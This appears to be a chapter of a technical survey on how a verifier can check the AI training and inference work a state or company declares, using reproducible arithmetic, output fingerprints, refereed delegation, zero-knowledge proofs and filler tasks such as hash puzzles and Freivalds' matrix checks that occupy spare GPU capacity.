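One remedy is to make every machine do its additions in the same order. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that does this and gives identical results on different Nvidia GPUs. It added less than 30 per cent to the time for large matrix multiplications, but around 60 per cent for running or training a language model with a billion parameters. If the 60 per cent figure held for much larger models, a prover would need about 1.6 times as many chips to do the same declared work in the same time.

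The working paper would let the prover work as usual and record whatever determines the order, including the model of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, the division of work between chips and the *batch size* (the number of requests the chips process together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it can be logged as a single number. A verifier with this information can reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, even on different hardware. The paper's author has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, using software not yet optimised for speed.

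### Measuring the mismatch

Karvonen and colleagues accept that some tokens will differ and measure by how much. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and much of the software that runs these models adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the prover and verifier generate the noise from the same starting number, called a *seed*, they should nearly always pick the same token. The verifier feeds the prover's answer through the model and checks what it would have picked at each position, given the prover's own text up to that point, so one mismatch doesn't cause others later on. Processing a finished text is also three to five times faster than generating it.

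Let z be a token's score plus its noise, as the verifier calculates it. If the verifier would have picked token v and the prover's record has token p, the mismatch at that position is:

d = z(v) − z(p)

The value of d is zero if the tokens are the same, small if rounding decided between two nearly tied tokens, and large if the declared model would have been very unlikely to choose the prover's token. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched when both sides were honest, but slightly wrong set-ups often matched on over 95 per cent, so the verifier has to average d over many tokens to tell the two apart.

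Much of the testing concerned *quantisation*, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs with less computation. A prover that declares a 16-bit model but runs a 4-bit copy does less work than the verifier thinks. In the earlier equation, B is then lower than B′, and the difference is hidden capacity. After 300 tokens, with false alarms held to 1 per cent, the method scored above 0.999 at telling 4-bit copies from honest runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the text at 8 bits, took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.

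The results were weaker when honest answers could come from several kinds of chip. For one of the three models tested, the standard average did not reliably detect a small change in the amount of randomness. Using the same hardware as the prover solved this, as did combining the scores differently. Someone also has to decide which set-ups count as honest. With that model, one widely used software package differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit shortcut did, and Karvonen and colleagues left the package out of their main comparison.

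A model's internal values provide more evidence per token. In *TOPLOC*, another method from 2025, the prover records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and the verifier compares them with its own. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's original threshold, which was the same for every model, fails to detect quantisation. Their more compact fingerprint detected 4-bit copies from two tokens. In their hardest test, it needed about 7 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 32 for the same accuracy.

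Both fingerprints show only that the declared model has processed the text, so the prover could have produced the text another way and run it through the model afterwards. According to the paper, this is pointless for a prover trying to save money, since the prover still has to run the correct model. But if processing a finished text is three to five times faster than generating it, the prover might save some computing.

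### Checking a small part of one computation

When two runs of a program disagree, *refereed delegation*, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described in 2013, lets a referee establish which is wrong with very little computing. Two parties run the same program and can commit to the state of their machines at any step. If they started from the same state and finished in different ones, they must have diverged at some first step. The referee compares their states at the halfway point to see which half contains that step, then halves that part, and so on. For a program with a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons, after which the referee runs the disputed step itself.

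Arun and colleagues adapted the method to AI training, where a single state can fill many gigabytes. Hashing the state of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, which is too slow to do after every step. The trainers therefore save a limited number of checkpoints. If there is a dispute, they re-run only the disputed stretch and save checkpoints closer together. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6 per cent of the training and store a few hundred gigabytes. With 100, they repeat about 1 per cent but store a few terabytes. Once the referee has found the training step where the runs diverged, it finds the first differing operation in that step and runs only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The method requires honest machines to agree exactly, which is why Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps.

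Because two parties each do all the work, this method takes at least twice as much computation as running the program once. Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes less than ten times as much, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof. Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwiesner proposed Truebit in 2017 to check computations on behalf of a blockchain. It settles disputes by the same kind of narrowing. It also plants deliberate errors and rewards whoever finds them, because people who never find a mistake may stop looking.

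The guarantee holds only if at least one party is honest. Two companies under orders from the same government could return the same false answer, and no dispute would arise. In a treaty audit, the second answer would have to come from the verifier's own re-run. If it differed from the prover's record, the two sides could narrow the disagreement to one operation small enough for each to repeat on its own equipment. This would show whose arithmetic was wrong, but not whether the error was deliberate.

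*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method that needs neither a second party nor a complete re-run. A neural network computes in layers, and each value is calculated from values in the layer before. The prover commits to all these values. The verifier picks a random value in the output and checks that it follows from the values that feed into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. Checking isolated values would be less effective, because the early layers of different models often produce similar values.

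For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof took 388 seconds on the same machine. The test distinguished the model from a closely related one on every path Anchuri and colleagues tried. They also tried to forge internal values that would fit the wrong model's output, but no forgery passed on any of about 3.5 million paths.

The method is much weaker against a prover that tampers with a single value. In a layer of N values, a random path has a 1/N chance of passing through the altered one. For a layer of 4,096 values, the sampling formula shows that the verifier needs about 12,300 paths for a 95 per cent chance of detection. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary tampering in language models as an open problem. Their checks also reveal some of the model's weights, which a state guarding its best model is unlikely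 to accept.

### Work that appears in no record

Sampling can't find a program that writes no records. If all the records the prover did write are true, f and P are both zero, however many records the verifier checks.

Network taps narrow this gap because they hash everything that passes through the fibres, whether or not the prover declared it. Traffic that the declared work can't account for would be suspicious, so a secret project would have to get its results out another way, for example by radio or through the power lines. According to the working paper, keeping such channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than closing them completely. At one kilobit per second, a secretly trained model of 100 gigabytes would take 25 years to transmit, but a 5,000-byte answer to a forbidden question would take 40 seconds.

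A secret project may not need to send anything out for months. If its data are already on the servers and its results can stay there, the taps have nothing to record. To rule out such a project, the verifier has to show that the declared work left no processor time or memory to spare.

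## Checking the declared program by mathematical proof

Re-execution tests only the sampled records, and that work has to be run again on machines the verifier trusts. A mathematical proof can cover every step of a computation, and the verifier can check it without repeating any of them. Four complexity theorists wrote in 1991 that a single reliable PC could monitor a herd of supercomputers with unreliable software and untested hardware. The 2015 review *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* describes how researchers turned this theory into working but very slow systems.

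### Writing a computation as polynomials

A computer running a program produces a *trace*, the list of intermediate values between input and output. The trace is a proof, because anyone can check that each value follows from earlier ones, but checking all of it takes as long as running the program. The prover therefore encodes the trace so that one false value changes almost the whole encoding, which lets the verifier check a few random places in the encoding instead of the whole trace.

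The first step is to write each operation as an equation, such as c = a × b. The numbers belong to a *finite field*, a limited set in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) are exact. The remainders after division by a prime form such a field. If the prime is 97, the field contains the whole numbers from 0 to 96, and 50 + 60 is 13. Unlike the arithmetic on AI chips, this arithmetic never rounds.

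The prover then turns its lists of values into polynomials. Suppose a program squares the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in three steps. The inputs lie on the line I(x) = x, where x is the number of the step. The correct results, 1, 4 and 9, lie on the curve R(x) = x². If the prover records 11 instead of 9, the simplest curve through its results is R(x) = 2x² − 3x + 2. The error in the rule "the result equals the input squared" is then:

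E(x) = R(x) − I(x)² = x² − 3x + 2 = (x − 1)(x − 2)

E is zero at only two of the field's 97 numbers, 1 and 2, so a verifier that tests E at a random number will catch the error with probability 95/97, or about 98 per cent. If it instead checked one of the three results at random, it would find the false one only a third of the time.

In most programs the values do not follow such a neat curve, and even an honest E is zero only at the steps themselves. The prover therefore has to supply another polynomial, Q, such that:

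E(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) × Q(x)

The right-hand side is zero at all three steps. If any step is wrong, no Q can make the two sides identical, but they may still agree at a few points. Two different polynomials whose highest power is d agree at no more than d points. For a three-step program of squarings, d is 4, so a false trace passes with probability at most 4/97.

Real systems use much larger fields. *Volatile and Persistent Memory for zkSNARKs via Algebraic Interactive Proofs*, by Ozdemir, Laufer and Boneh, uses a field with about 2²⁵⁵ elements. Even for a program with a billion steps, a false trace would pass one random test with a probability below one in 2²²⁰.

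The prover must fix its polynomials before it learns the random point, or it could choose false ones that agree at that point. It does this with a *polynomial commitment*, a short value that fixes an entire polynomial. The prover can later reveal the polynomial's value at one point and prove that this value matches the commitment.

### The sum-check protocol

Many statements about a computation say that a very long sum has a certain value. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found a way to check such a sum without adding it up, the *sum-check protocol*. Suppose the prover says that

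g(x, y, z) = 2x + xy + 3yz

adds up to 16 over the eight ways of setting x, y and z to 0 or 1. The arithmetic is again in the field of 97 numbers.

1. The prover adds up over y and z only and sends the result, s₁(x) = 10x + 3. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 3 + 13 = 16. It then picks a random number, say 5, and calculates s₁(5) = 53.
2. The prover sets x to 5, adds up over z and sends s₂(y) = 13y + 20. The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 20 + 33 = 53. It picks 4 and calculates s₂(4) = 72.
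3. The prover sets y to 4 and sends s₃(z) = 12z + 30. The verifier checks that s₃(0) + s₃(1) = 30 + 42 = 72. It picks 3 and calculates s₃(3) = 66.
4. The verifier works out g(5, 4, 3) for itself. The answer is 10 + 20 + 36 = 66, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover says the total is 17. In the first round it has to send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 17, such as 11x + 3. This line meets the true one, 10x + 3, only at x = 0. If the verifier picks 5, the prover has to defend a value of 58 when the true value is 53, so it has to send another false line in the next round. The prover escapes only if the verifier picks a point where the false and true lines meet, which has a chance of at most 1/97 in each round and at most 3/97 overall. Otherwise, the verifier's own calculation of g at the end shows that the prover's claim is false.

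With 30 variables the sum has over a billion terms, but the verifier makes only 30 short checks and calculates g once. The prover still has to go through all the terms, though their number halves each round. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that each number in the product of two matrices is this kind of sum. Neural networks consist largely of matrix products, so sum-check suits them. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

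### From conversations to short proofs

In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum used sum-check to verify whole computations. They arranged the computation in layers, so that each value depends only on the layer before. The output is then a sum over values in the second-to-last layer, and sum-check reduces checking the output to checking a claim about that layer at a single random point. The prover and verifier repeat this until they reach the input, which the verifier already has. In earlier protocols of this kind, the prover's work grew exponentially with the size of the computation. A later refinement by Justin Thaler cut the prover's work to 10 to 100 times that of running the program, but only for programs with a very regular structure.

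Another method uses *probabilistically checkable proofs*. The prover writes out one long encoded proof, in which any error shows up almost everywhere. In theory the verifier needs to read only three randomly chosen bits, though repeating the test gives more certainty. Early versions of these proofs would have needed more bits than there are atoms in the universe. In 1992 Joe Kilian showed that the prover can commit to the proof with a hash and then reveal only the places the verifier asks about, instead of sending the whole proof.

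The prover can also produce a proof without interacting with the verifier. The verifier's questions in sum-check are just random numbers, so the prover can generate them by hashing everything it has sent so far. The result is a single file that anyone can check. However, a cheating prover can now retry in private until a false proof passes. With a 3/97 chance of success per attempt, it would need only a few dozen attempts, which is another reason to use enormous fields.

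Cryptographers call a proof of this kind a *SNARK*, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Argument" means the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power. According to Ozdemir and colleagues, existing SNARKs can be a few hundred bytes long and take a few milliseconds to check, but making one generally takes thousands of times as much work as the original computation.

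### Keeping the program and the data secret

A short proof may still reveal secrets. In the sum-check example, the line 10x + 3 gives the verifier information about the coefficients of g, which could be the weights of a private model. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. The formal test is whether somebody without the secrets could produce messages that look just like the real ones. If so, the messages can't contain the secrets. Provers achieve this by mixing random values into what they send. (Physicists have proposed zero-knowledge methods for inspecting nuclear warheads as well.)

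With zero-knowledge proofs, an AI company can commit to its model's weights and prove that the committed model gave a certain answer, without revealing the weights. These proofs show that the same model gave every answer, but not that it is the model the parties agreed on, so the verifier must also know what the company committed to.

One solution is for the company to also prove what the committed model scores on a test. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the company commits to its weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't tune the model to them. The score might measure the model's ability in some field, or how often it refuses dangerous requests. The weights stay secret, but the auditor knows the model's architecture. The proof doesn't show how the company trained the model, or whether it trained the model at all.

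### What proofs of AI computations cost

The first working systems were slow even for the verifier. In the 2015 review, multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices in the ordinary way took 3.5 milliseconds, and every system tested took longer than that to check a proof of the result. In 2023 Garg and colleagues produced a proof of training for a statistical model with about 1,000 parameters. The proof took ten minutes to generate, after an hour of preparation, and was 350 megabytes in size. A 2024 system called Kaizen proved the training of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, but needed about 15 minutes for each training step.

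Also in 2024, zkLLM proved that a language model with 13 billion parameters had correctly processed 2,048 tokens. The proof took 803 seconds on one GPU. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model. It reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds a step, depending on how many numbers the fine-tuning adjusts. At 17 seconds a step, 10,000 steps would take 47 hours to prove. The prover can then combine the 10,000 proofs into one in about nine minutes.

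These are some of the reported costs. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are not directly comparable.

| What the proof covers | Time to prove | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model processing a text (zkLLM, measured by Anchuri and colleagues) | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| 124-million-parameter model writing a text (DeepProve) | about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per token | not given | 1 to 4 seconds |
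| One fine-tuning step (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | 17 to 31 seconds | 220 kB | 8 milliseconds |
| One fine-tuning step, 3 to 13 billion parameters (VeriLoRA) | 122 to 249 seconds | not given | not given |
| Test score of a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Liang and colleagues) | 41 to 59 seconds, plus 2 to 3 minutes once for the commitment | about 20 MB | under half a second |

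The times from Liang and colleagues are estimates, which they obtained by measuring the operations separately on synthetic data and adding up the results.

VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the training steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives several reasons. AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, which takes 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total for one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model. An 80-gigabyte chip can handle this only because the software works through the layers one at a time.

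Dividing the work by layer also lets many machines share it. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof of about 7 kilobytes for each layer of a small model, so the prover can make them all at once. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. The fastest proving rate in the survey comes from a company's blog post that has not been peer-reviewed. It reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, about 20 times zkLLM's rate for a model less than half the size.

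A thousandfold overhead also makes hidden capacity harder to estimate, because proving uses computing too. Suppose the declared program takes one unit of work and its proof takes 1,000. If the verifier overestimates the work needed for the proof by 1 per cent, the prover can hide 10 units of other work, ten times what the declared program uses. The prover could make its proofs on separate machines, but inspectors would have to watch those as well.

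The random-path checks of Anchuri and colleagues and the re-execution of a sample are both far cheaper, but neither covers the whole computation.

### A proposal for the largest training runs

Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this impracticality is "paradigm-bound rather than fundamental". They attribute it to two features of existing systems, which try to prove every operation and first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Because of that conversion, the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

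Their alternative works like this:

1. Before training, the prover commits to its data, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, its chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. Network taps independently hash the traffic between servers.
3. Once the prover has fixed these hashes, the verifier picks steps, and values within them, at random.
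4. The prover re-runs the chosen steps. It then proves in zero knowledge that the chosen values match the hashes and follow from the declared procedure, including the way the chips round.

The taps are there because a prover could otherwise commit to a consistent record of training that never took place.

The paper works out the cost for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. Its proof system needs about 90 equations to check one multiplication and addition with rounding. Checking every such operation in one training step would take around 5 × 10¹⁸ equations. If the verifier instead samples 4,605 values from each of most of the matrix products, a step needs 2.6 × 10¹³ equations, which take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. The sample would miss an error affecting 1 per cent of a product's values only once in 10²⁰ attempts. The paper's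 suggested mix of proofs for a whole run costs $326,000, a third of a per cent of a $100 million training budget. Making the training exactly repeatable and hashing the values would add 2 to 10 per cent.

Most of this saving comes from sampling. The proposal makes it plausible that a verifier could afford to prove selected pieces of a large run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weaker result than an affordable proof of the whole run. If 1 per cent of the steps were false, an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen steps would miss all the false ones only about once in 23,000 times, but proving 1,000 complete steps would cost $14 million. The suggested mix proves only ten complete steps, which have about a 10 per cent chance of including a false one, along with more than 10,000 smaller pieces. If only one step in a run of 100,000 were false, even the $14 million audit would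 miss it 99 per cent of the time.

The method works better against provers that understate how much they trained. If a prover used twice as much data as it had committed to, half of its steps would contain undeclared data, and checking seven random steps would detect this with 99 per cent probability. The paper estimates that the proofs needed to enforce a limit on a run's total computation would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

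Very little of the system exists. The paper labels only one item in its overhead estimate as measured, the slowdown from making training repeatable, which was 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The proving times assume that each GPU handles a million equations a second, which the paper says may be optimistic. Kaizen and VeriLoRA prove *backpropagation*, the part of training that works backwards through the network to adjust the weights, but only in whole-number arithmetic. Nobody has proved it for a language model in the chips' own arithmetic. The paper calls doing so its riskiest milestone and says that failure would mean redesigning the protocol.

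Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable prototype in about three years, if researchers make progress on 13 open problems. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or designs that use only some of a model's parameters for each token. Many of the newest models depend on at least one of these. The claim that the obstacles come from current methods is reasonable, but it has not been tested on those models.

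### What a correctness proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that a given program, run on a given input, produces a given output. It doesn't show when or on which machine the prover did the work.

A proof also does not show how much computing the prover did. Suppose a prover shows that it knows two large prime factors of a 600-digit number. Finding them would take more computing than anyone has, but the prover could have chosen the two primes first and multiplied them in an instant. Ordinary programs allow less extreme shortcuts, such as reusing stored results or using a faster algorithm that gives the same answer.

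The proof doesn't show that the computer is running nothing else. In the training proposal, each proof can include a running total of operations and show that it is below an agreed limit, but the total covers only the declared run. The taps can also miss undeclared work, because traffic between chips inside one server never passes through them.

A verifier can use a fresh challenge to establish when part of the work was done. The training proposal begins with such a challenge. After the prover has committed to its data, the verifier picks random examples from them, and the prover has to carry out one full training step on those examples and prove the result. The prover couldn't have known which examples would be picked, so it must have done that step after the challenge arrived. This works only if the challenge changes the computation. If the verifier's random string goes only into the proof,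 the prover can make a new proof of an answer it computed earlier.

A deadline limits how late the model could have run, but slow proofs make that limit loose. A 13-billion-parameter model can process 2,048 tokens in a fraction of a second, while zkLLM needed over 13 minutes to prove the result. If the verifier allows 15 minutes for the proof, it learns little about when the model ran within those 15 minutes. It can instead demand a hash of the answer within a second and accept the proof later. If the proof shows that the hashed answer was right, the prover must have had the answer before the deadline. Late or missing proofs must count as failures, because if the verifier chose another challenge instead, the prover could skip any that would expose it.

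If nobody knows a faster way to do the work, a correct answer on time also shows that the prover had access to a machine of at least a certain speed. That machine could be in another building, and the prover's own machines could have had spare capacity. To rule out spare capacity, the verifier has to make the challenges large and frequent enough to use all of it.

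## Occupying spare processors with checkable work

A filler task has to take a lot of computation to do and little to check, and the verifier has to know how much computation doing it takes. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed tasks with the first two properties in 1992 as a defence against junk email. The sender would have to compute a *pricing function*, such as a square root modulo a prime number, for each message. This would be a negligible burden for somebody sending one email but a heavy one for somebody sending a million. The task depended on the time, the destination and the message, so the sender couldn't reuse an old answer.

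A spammer could still spend weeks computing answers for a large batch of future messages and then send them all at once, because nothing in the task is unpredictable, as Jakobsson and Juels point out in *Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols*. Their definition of a proof of work therefore requires the prover to show that it did a certain amount of computing between the verifier's challenge and its own reply. A proof is (w, p)-hard if a prover with limited memory that does at most w steps of computation in that interval has a chance of at most about p of convincing the verifier, however much it computed beforehand.

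Jakobsson and Juels also define when two proofs are *independent*, which roughly means that doing them together takes as much work as doing them separately. A verifier that sends thousands of puzzles an hour needs them to be independent, because if the prover could solve two puzzles with the work of one, half the capacity meant for the filler would be free.

### What a stream of puzzles measures

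The payroll machine's hash puzzles follow a design called Hashcash, which Adam Back proposed in 1997 and Bitcoin later adopted. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover needs 1/p attempts on average.

A failed attempt gives no clue about where the answer is, so a prover that has already tried for a minute is no closer than one that has just started. The solving times therefore follow an exponential distribution. If μ is the average time, the chance that a puzzle is still unsolved after time t is:

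P(T > t) = e^(−t/μ)

The payroll machine can spare four million hashes a second, and a puzzle takes about a million on average, so the average solving time μ is about 0.26 seconds. Half the puzzles take less than 0.18 seconds, 5 per cent take more than three times the average, and about one in 150 takes more than five times the average. A single late answer is therefore very weak evidence of cheating.

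An average over many puzzles is much more informative. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so an average of n solving times has a relative error of about 1/√n. A hundred solutions measure the machine's hash rate to about 10 per cent, and 10,000 measure it to about 1 per cent. Gupta, Saia and Young (2017), in *Proof of Work Without All the Work*, use a bound on the chance of a large error. The probability that the work needed for n solutions differs from its expected value by a fraction ε or more is at most:

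2e^(−ε²n / (2(1 + ε)))

For 10,000 solutions and an error of 3 per cent, this comes to 2.5 per cent.

The payroll machine solves an average of about 13,700 puzzles in an hour, so an hour's count measures its rate with a standard error of about 0.85 per cent. The verifier can't demand all 13,700, because an honest prover would fall short about half the time. If the verifier accepts results up to two standard errors below the average, an honest prover fails only about one hour in 44. But a dishonest prover can divert 1.7 per cent of the filler's share to other work and still pass about half the time.

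Easier puzzles mostly solve this problem. If the verifier asks for ten zero bits instead of twenty, the machine finds about 3,900 answers a second, and the verifier receives the 10,000 answers it needs in under three seconds. After an hour, the statistical error is below 0.03 per cent. The verifier has to check 3,900 hashes a second, a thousandth of the prover's work. Gupta and colleagues also build each of their puzzles from many easier ones, so that honest participants reliably finish on time.

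Jakobsson and Juels describe a puzzle whose solving time depends less on luck. The verifier hashes a random string and sends the prover the hash and the string without its last k bits. The prover must find the missing bits, which takes at most 2ᵏ attempts. The number of attempts is equally likely to be anything up to that maximum, so the standard deviation of the solving time is 58 per cent of the mean, and the verifier needs a third as many puzzles for the same precision.

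### Matching the filler to the chip

Hash puzzles measure a processor's hash rate very well, but the hash rate is a poor measure of how busy an AI chip is. Hash functions shift, add and compare bits, which a GPU does in its ordinary arithmetic units. AI programs mostly multiply matrices, and the GPU has separate units for that. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90 per cent of the floating-point operations in large language models. A GPU could be hashing at full speed while its matrix units did nothing. A hidden program couldn't use those units fully, because it would compete with the hashing for power, memory traffic and the circuits that issue instructions, but the verifier couldn't work out from the hash rate how much it could use.

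Other machines can also hash far more efficiently than GPUs. A modern Bitcoin-mining machine computes more than a hundred trillion hashes a second, thousands of times as many as a GPU. One such machine, hidden in the building, could answer the puzzles meant for thousands of GPUs. The verifier could pick a hash function that no existing mining machine computes, but a state that designs its own chips could build a machine that does.

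*Memory-hard functions* reduce this advantage. They fill a block of memory with data and then keep reading from places that depend on what they have just read. Special hardware helps less because it has to wait for memory too. *PoSME* (Condrey, 2026) puts the advantage of special chips at 8 to 16 times for Argon2id, a widely used memory-hard function, and at about 2 times for a new design that follows a long chain of unpredictable addresses. However, GPUs ran the new design 14 to 19 times slower than an ordinary consumer processor. It would therefore be a poor filler for GPUs, since the prover could move the work to cheap desktop computers. These numbers come from a preprint by the design's developer and need independent confirmation.

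A *sequential delay function* is a long chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before, such as squaring a number over and over modulo a very large number. A thousand processors can't finish one chain any sooner than one can. With a *verifiable* delay function, the prover also sends a short proof that the result is right, so the verifier needn't repeat the chain. A correct result is good evidence that time has passed, but one chain occupies only a tiny part of a GPU. The verifier would have to send hundreds or thousands of chains at once, and even these would leave the matrix units idle. Condrey knows of no limit on how much faster a special chip could run the chains.

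To occupy the matrix units, the verifier can simply ask the prover to multiply matrices.

| Filler task | What it mainly occupies | What it leaves free | Where it might run more cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzles | ordinary arithmetic units | matrix units and nearly all the memory | mining machines |
| Memory-hard functions | memory and the connection to it | matrix units | special chips; ordinary processors for some designs |
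| Many delay functions at once | ordinary arithmetic units, for a predictable time | matrix units and most of the memory | chips with faster arithmetic |
| Matrix multiplication | matrix units | much of the memory | other AI chips |

An AI chip has separate capacities for matrix arithmetic, ordinary arithmetic and memory traffic, and the declared program uses a different share of each. When a chatbot writes text, the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, which leaves the matrix units partly idle. Training a model keeps them much busier. A verifier that is mainly worried about hidden training should therefore fill the matrix units first.

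### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes about 2n³ operations. For n = 16,384, that is about 8.8 trillion operations, which take an H100 about 9 milliseconds at its full 16-bit speed. The verifier can check the result with far fewer operations by using a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977.

Suppose the prover says that the product of two n × n matrices, X and Y, is Z. The verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and calculates Yr, then X(Yr), and finally Zr. If Z is the product, X(Yr) equals Zr. Each of the three calculations multiplies a matrix by a vector, which takes 2n² operations, so the check takes 6n². For n = 16,384, that is about 1.6 billion operations, roughly 5,500 times fewer than multiplying X by Y.

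Here is a small example. Let X have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let Y have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover returns 51 instead of 50. The verifier picks r = (1, 1) and gets:

Yr = (11, 15)

X(Yr) = (41, 93)

Zr = (41, 94)

The last two differ, so the verifier rejects the answer. With r = (1, 0) it would have missed the error, because the zero cancels the column containing the false number. A false product passes the check for each random vector with probability at most 1/2. Five vectors reduce this to 1/32, and twenty reduce it to about one in a million.

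Rounding could cause false alarms here too, but the verifier can avoid rounding by choosing matrices of small whole numbers. The H100's matrix units can multiply 8-bit whole numbers and add up the results in 32 bits. For matrices of this size, no total can exceed about 270 million, which fits easily in 32 bits, so every machine that does the calculation gets exactly the same answer.

The size of the answers is a bigger problem. At 32 bits per number, a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix takes up about 1.1 gigabytes, and an H100 could produce more than a hundred of them a second, far more data than its link to the rest of the server can carry. The verifier would have to collect a hash of each product and ask to see only a few in full. Instead of sending the input matrices, it could also send a short random seed from which the prover generates them. But with so little traffic, the prover could send this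 work to a distant GPU as easily as it could send the payroll machine's puzzles, unless the verifier cut the connection.

### How wrong the filler's cost can be

Over a long stream of puzzles, the statistical error in estimating how much computing the filler takes is tiny. The serious errors come from ways of doing the same task with less computing.

In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two matrices using seven multiplications of half-size matrices instead of eight, with some extra additions. Using this method once saves up to 12.5 per cent of the work, which would free up to 5 units of a 40-unit filler. Applying it again to the smaller matrices saves more. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, think such fast methods are unlikely to be practical, because they save time only on enormous matrices or need a lot of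 memory. That is probably right for the most advanced methods. It is less reassuring for a single round of Strassen's method, because even a small saving would help a prover that wants to hide something.

Better software has a similar effect. If the best public program reaches 75 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed and the prover has a private one that reaches 80 per cent, the prover finishes the filler in 6 per cent less time. The chip's theoretical speed limits this gain. The prover can also save work by using less precise arithmetic if the check tolerates rounding errors, so the safest filler uses whole numbers at the chip's fastest precision.

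The prover must not choose the matrices for this kind of filler, so the seed has to come from the verifier or from a source that neither side controls. Komargodski and colleagues describe two other 2025 papers, by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir and by Braverman and Newman, that show how to create matrices that look random but that anyone with a secret key can multiply very quickly. A prover that supplied such matrices could appear to be working hard while doing almost nothing. Dwork and Naor had included a similar trapdoor on purpose, so that an authority could issue "postage" with little computation.

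A verifier might look for a task that can be done in only one way. Jakobsson and Juels discuss earlier work by Cai and colleagues on such tasks, called *uncheatable benchmarks*, which were meant to stop manufacturers from exaggerating the speed of their machines. But a prover running such a task as filler gains by making it look slower than it is, and no benchmark can force the prover to show its best software.

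### Four probes on real GPUs

Monfared and colleagues tested whether a verifier can use tasks like these to tell how busy a GPU is without trusting the chip or the server it sits in. They used Nvidia's H100 and its T4, a small chip from 2018. In each experiment, they measured how quickly the chip answered, first with only the task running and then while the chip also ran a language model.

The first probe, run on the T4, was a hash puzzle based on Argon2id. A thousand solving times followed the expected exponential curve. In a second experiment, with 300 puzzles per condition, a model using about 2 gigabytes of the chip's memory slowed the answers moderately, and one using about 9 gigabytes slowed them more.

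For the second probe, the T4 ran up to 256 delay functions in parallel. Their solving times varied much less than those of the hash puzzles and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. Language models slowed this probe too, by an amount that depended on which parts of the chip each model used. The delay functions run on the ordinary arithmetic units, so programs that needed the same units slowed them most.

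The third probe consisted of matrix puzzles on the H100, with 32,768 × 32,768 matrices and five rounds of Freivalds' check. Larger language models again caused longer delays. This probe is the most relevant of the four to hidden training because it occupies the matrix units.

The fourth tested memory instead of computation. Monfared and colleagues put 60 gigabytes of random data in the H100's own memory and asked for a hash of it, keyed to a fresh random number. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory. A model with 72 billion parameters didn't fit beside the data and pushed some of the data out, so the delay revealed that the model was there.

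To compare the probes' overhead, Monfared and colleagues ran each one for ten minutes alongside a language model. The three computing probes, which ran continuously, added what the paper calls "non-trivial power overhead", took up GPU memory and noticeably slowed the model. The memory probe ran at random moments, up to two minutes apart, and had almost no effect on power or speed, though it occupied most of the memory by design.

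A verifier couldn't save power by running the computing probes only occasionally. A surprise test can catch a prover that has moved tens of gigabytes out of memory, because moving them back takes time. But a processor can switch tasks almost at once, so a hidden program could pause whenever a challenge arrived. The filler has to run for a whole hour to show that a processor has no time to spare during that hour.

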